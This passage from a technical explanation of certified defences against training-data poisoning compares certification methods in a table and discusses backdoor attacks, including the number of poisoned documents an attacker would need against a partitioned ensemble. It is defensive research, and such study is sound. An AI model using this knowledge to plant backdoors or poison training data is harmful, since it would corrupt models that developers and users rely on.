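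|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber-type bound | Fraction ε | Average over inputs | Independent, and close to the model | The estimator in the theorem |
| Partition and vote | Number of changes | A single input | None | The ensemble as trained |
| Differential privacy | Number of changes | A single input | None | The randomised training procedure |
| Intervals on training | Number per batch | Any input or test set | None | One run, with its seed |
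| Exact certification | Number of changes | A chosen input or test set | None | One run, with its seed |

A limit on the number of poisoned examples fits the evidence on backdoors, where success depends more on the number than on the fraction. Adding data can also raise that limit, because doubling the corpus while keeping each part the same size doubles the number of models and the typical certificate. An attacker who needed 250 documents against one ordinary model would need twice as many to overturn the same share of the votes.

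Certificates need no assumptions about clean data because they guarantee only that a prediction would have been the same without the poison, not that it is correct. A model that always answers "cat" has a perfect certificate for every input. A Huber-type bound limits the distance to the clean distribution, so it must assume that the clean data are independent and close to the model. Levine and Feizi count only correct predictions in their certified accuracy, which they can do because their test images are labelled, but a developer has no labels for the inputs that users will send.
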